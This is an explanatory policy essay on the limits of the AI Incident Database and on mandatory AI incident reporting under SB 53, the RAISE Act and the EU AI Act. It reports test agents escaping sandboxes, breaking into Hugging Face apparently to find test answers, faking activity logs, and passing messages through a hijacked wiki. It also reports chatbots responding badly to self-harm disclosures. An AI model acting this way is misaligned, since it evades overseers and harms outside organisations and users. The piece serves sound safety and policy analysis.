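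These biases would not distort a trend if they stayed the same from year to year, because they would cancel out when one year's count is divided by another's. Mengesha and colleagues partly rely on this assumption. But Atherton's comment about media scrutiny and his recent search of the Kosovo press both suggest that the biases are changing.

### The chatbot and self-harm case

Mengesha and colleagues tried their method by estimating how many conversations there were, in 2024 and in 2025, in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them.

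A language model searched the AIID and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It also estimated how many instances of harm each entry covered, which gave totals of 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

Both 2024 entries were about individual suicides. The 2025 entries included six individual cases and three reports of safety tests, but almost the whole increase came from two entries that each covered many people. One drew on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on a review of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms. The OpenAI figure counts users who show such signs, whether or not the chatbot answered them well.

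For a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues turned to usage data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published test results showing how often its models responded well. By extending these figures to all chatbots, they estimated that the number of such conversations in the US rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. By the same estimate, conversations with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to about 33%.

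The number of entries rose sixfold, the estimated harm rose by a factor of 1.7, and the harm per conversation fell by nearly half. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while each use becomes less harmful. When they allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, they gave this classification a probability of only 58.6%.

Even that may be generous, because it applies the improvement from OpenAI's tests of its own models to the whole market. Companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers, may behave quite differently from ChatGPT. OpenAI also ran its tests on "challenging" conversations, so the estimated number of bad responses is probably too high. The incident records supplied examples and a minimum figure but had little influence on the result.

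### Would a bigger collection help?

When Mengesha and colleagues compared the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor with the AIID, the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AIID had 1,460 incidents. The monitor uses language models to identify incidents and hazards in clusters of news articles from a commercial news platform.

The monitor and AIID count incidents differently, however. The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a crash and the lawsuit that follows a month later may become separate incidents, whereas AIID editors attach both to one record. The monitor also includes general articles about a trend. On the self-harm question, it returned 77 matches for 2025, but three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles. The much smaller AIID had six, though these included suicidal thoughts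 as well as acts.

On other subjects, the monitor records far more incidents. After Allmendinger and colleagues removed the monitor's hazards and merged duplicates across their three sources, the AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 incidents, and the monitor added 6,129. AIAAIC relies on human editors, as the AIID does, but it also covers "controversies", as its full name indicates, so its unit of counting differs from both the AIID's and the monitor's.

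In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same three sources to study harm to children. Of their 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They had removed duplicates, so some incidents credited to one source may also be in another, but a study using only the AIID would probably still miss most of the harm to children that the press has reported. Combining the three sources fills some of that gap, but it can't add harms that no journalist or court recorded.

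### Which uses hold up

Atherton and McGregor concede most of this in their editing guide. They say the database is strongest as a "map of documented events" and weakest when people treat it as a complete census. They tell researchers not to present counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, and not to take a lack of records as evidence that a country or sector has no incidents.

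Many uses of the database depend on individual cases rather than totals. These include a risk officer's search for ways machine translation can go wrong, Hoffmann's mechanisms, and the history of the Westfield case. Comparisons within the records can also be valid, as with Alphabet's disclosures, if press bias is unlikely to explain the difference.

Counts can sometimes serve as a minimum for actual harm, but only after someone reads the entries and removes those that don't show any. The database accepts allegations and near harms, and the matches Mengesha and colleagues found included safety tests, so their treatment of the counts as a hard lower bound on harm is too strong.

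Incident counts are not a reliable way to rank companies. Atherton and McGregor note that a high count may reflect a wide range of products or a change in how editors apply tags. Trends in the count are more useful for deciding what to investigate. Booth reported that since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. A shift that large is a good reason to read the deepfake records and look for better data, such as fraud surveys, on how many people are affected.

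## What does the database miss that mandatory reporting could catch?

The clearest gap is near misses, events that almost caused harm. CSET's first taxonomy had a field for them, and the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 15 near misses, 41 cases of harm and 44 unclear cases. That tally covers only 100 classified incidents, while the database now has about 1,800 incident IDs.

Even so, 15 in 100 looks low for near misses. Most systems fail harmlessly far more often than they hurt someone, so a complete record would probably have more near misses than harms.

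Near misses rarely appear in the database, for two reasons. Suppose a company's monitoring software cuts off an AI agent that is trying to leave its test environment. Nobody outside the company is affected, so no journalist hears about it. Even if the company published an account, editors would usually leave it out under their rule on built-in safeguards. Atherton and McGregor could change that rule in their guide, but they can't make companies share their logs.

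Aviation learns of many near misses through voluntary reports, so relying on volunteers doesn't explain the gap. But aviation's reports come from the people who were there. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can describe the mistake to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the report. The FAA agrees not to use the report against the pilot, except for accidents or crimes.

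*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical US industries. It counts at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of workers, including flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers, and cites an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. The estimate covers collisions rather than near misses, but it shows how complete a largely voluntary system can be when witnesses know where to report.

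### The 2026 test escapes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach.

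That announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its search had missed. These contained a fourth case, which Anthropic described in a later assessment.

The editors' notes in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) and *Incident 1627* (2026) give most of the dates needed to compare when the events happened with when they were disclosed.

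| Case | Event | Public disclosure | Database record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face (Incident 1604) | About 9–13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | By the end of July |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Incident 1627) | Unknown, but no earlier than April | 30 July | 7 August |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | 9 September | 9 September or later |

In the first two cases, the editors had a record within about two weeks of the company's announcement. The delays before disclosure were longer, up to four months for Opus 4.7 and about eight months for Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't say when the Opus 4.7 case happened, so the editors used the disclosure date. A researcher who sorts incidents by date could therefore place it months too late.

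The database can also be slow to add incidents. An incident in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model posted details of its escape from a test environment is dated 7 April, but Atherton seems to have added it in the second half of July, judging by its ID number and his summer roundup.

The Hugging Face record has 12 reports, including official accounts from both companies. Richards and colleagues had found such accounts to be very rare in the database, and the editors had these only because the companies chose to publish them.

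A legal duty to report might not have brought the Anthropic cases out sooner, because reporting deadlines usually run from the moment a company discovers an incident, and Anthropic didn't know about these until it went looking. OpenAI, by contrast, acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. If a law had required companies to report such activity within 15 days, a notice would have been due by mid-June, weeks before the breach. But the early signs may not have looked serious enough to report.

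Another OpenAI agent entered nonpublic parts of an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page. *Information Age* (2026) reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" that nobody told the Australian government until September.

### What the law requires

California and the EU already require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents to an authority. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

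Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes two reporting duties in the EU AI Act. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring or policing. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the underlying high-risk rules until December 2027 or later, so its practical effect so far is uncertain.

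| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental-rights law | Market surveillance authorities | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No automatic publication |
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | No automatic publication |
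| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Notices go to the office, not to a public register |

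act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the wording of Article 55, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that Article 73 puts the most comprehensive duties on providers, meaning the organisations that develop a system or have it developed. The 72-hour deadline comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which describes the law before its final amendments. The final version aligns it more closely with California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that members of the public will be able to report too.

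Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true, which means certain kinds of event that contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage;
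- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and no one has suggested that the damage approached a billion dollars. The remaining criterion is deception, the only one of the four that doesn't require actual harm.

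California's AI law excludes deception only when it happens during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception. In late August, after the hearing, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the developer's monitors. The state could still reply that the faking didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and the law's wording could support either side.

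The legal position in the EU is also unclear. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but Anselm Küsters, a digital policy expert at the research institute cep, argues that it may not have had to. He points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market and ties Article 55 to market access. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was never released.

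OpenAI also filed a report with the Commission about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. A spokesperson confirmed that the report existed but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the "undue delay" standard.

California is even more secretive, since SB 53 exempts the notices from the state's public-records law. The legislature reasoned that the notices might contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response to an incident. That is a fair reason to withhold technical details temporarily, but a weaker one for keeping the whole notice secret indefinitely.

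### A mandatory scheme that already works

US crash reporting for automated vehicles shows how many incidents a broader duty to report can bring in. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, ordered carmakers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It publishes the data with some details removed. Its first summaries, released in June 2022, covered about ten months and included 130 crashes with automated driving systems and 392 with driver assistance, a combined total of about 50 a month.

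From May to July 2026, the AIID added 18 incidents, or six a month, to its entire physical autonomy category, including incidents involving delivery robots, a surgical navigation system and a naval vessel. The years and definitions differ too much for an exact comparison. But far more robotaxis were on the road in 2026, so the database is probably missing a large majority of the crashes the order was designed to capture. Many of those are minor collisions that no newspaper would cover.

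The order has gaps too. Companies often learn about crashes through a car's data connection, so a firm with better-connected cars may report more of them. The order also covers only crashes, so a public archive can sometimes do better on near misses. The database includes two incidents whose titles don't mention a collision: a Zoox robotaxi that crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic, and a Waymo that drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, where the passenger got out.

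### What the new laws leave out

Hardly any of the database's recent incidents look reportable under SB 53. Of the 148 incident IDs that Atherton added from May to July 2026, 27 were about scams and impersonation, 25 were about political influence, 19 were about errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records, and 12 were about synthetic sexual images. Only 11 were about AI agents and cybersecurity, the group that includes the Hugging Face incident. These numbers partly reflect what Atherton chose to research, but they show the range of incidents the laws omit.

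Much of the harm recorded in the database comes from people and organisations that would never file a notice. A fraudster who clones a voice won't report it, and the company whose software he used may not know. Deployers, the organisations that use AI systems built by others, mostly have no duty to report under the American frontier AI laws. In Incident 1695, software for transcribing medical appointments reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic-mushroom use to an Australian patient's file. In Incident 1828, the agents that tried to exploit Epoch AI's website belonged to a safety-testing firm, Trajectory Labs, rather than to the company that built the model.

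CalMatters (2025) reported similar criticism of SB 53. The law doesn't cover systems that governments use to profile people or score them for fraud, as the Dutch benefits system did, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes disinformation and discrimination. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, though CalMatters wrote that the law only targets companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only developers above that revenue can be fined for failing to report. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a firm of that size. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

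Article 73 would fill some of these gaps if it takes full effect, because it covers high-risk uses and harms to fundamental rights. It wouldn't cover most scams or deepfakes.

### The case for combining systems

Wei and Heim argue that a reporting system meant for learning from failures usually needs a different design from one meant to hold someone responsible for them. An engineer is less likely to admit a mistake to an agency that can fine her employer for it. They therefore suggest that policymakers may need several systems, such as a confidential one for industry staff and another that lets the public prompt an investigation. Eight of the nine industries they studied have some form of incident reporting beyond independent databases.

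For AI, mandatory notices would cover the most serious events, including those a company would prefer to hide. Confidential reports from staff would cover near misses. A public archive would cover everything else that outsiders can see, and let anyone compare the official account with other evidence. Wei and Heim mention that Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, who sits on the Collaborative's board, have proposed one reporting standard for governments, companies and non-profits to share. The AIID's incident IDs could help with such a standard, as CVE numbers do for software flaws.

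*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on what data developers must keep, and better ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. The case for better tracing is strong because Hugging Face went five days without public confirmation of who was behind its attackers.

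Independent investigation may matter even more. Aviation investigators don't let the airline set the limits of a crash inquiry, but METR and Redwood Research examined the OpenAI incident only with OpenAI's permission and on its terms. Mission Local reports that they had access to 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem.

The most obvious objection to requiring laboratories to report near misses is that it could produce an enormous number of trivial notices, since a laboratory may run hundreds of thousands of tests and many will include some odd behaviour. The threshold for reporting would have to be something like an agent reaching a real outside system or getting past a control meant to stop it.

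Widening the duty to more companies is harder. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that thresholds based on computing power miss the risks from AI agents, which depend on what an agent can do and where people use it. Developers of open models often can't see what happens to their models after release, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. That makes sense, but it would bring in many small firms, which would need a much simpler form than frontier laboratories do. Matias and Zhang call for infrastructure that lowers the cost of reporting.

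Liability is a harder problem, because McGregor's point about plaintiffs' lawyers applies to notices as well as to internal records. The Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and GovAI proposes trying out "safe harbor" arrangements that would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. Negligent firms could use these arrangements to avoid liability. A reasonable compromise is to protect the report itself but leave the underlying facts open to lawsuits and enforcement, so that an injured person loses no legal recourse she would otherwise have had.

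An AI engineer also has less to gain from an aviation-style promise than a pilot does, because she has no licence to lose. She mainly needs protection from her employer. SB 53 offers some by banning retaliation against safety staff who report certain dangers and requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Staff do seem to have concerns to report through such channels. According to a *New York Times* article attached to the Hugging Face record, two OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with top executives months earlier, and the executives ignored them.

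Mandatory schemes also suffer from under-reporting. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or any regulator, discovered the takeover of the German wiki, and companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the first summary lists no incidents, readers won't easily be able to tell whether the year was safe or companies failed to report.
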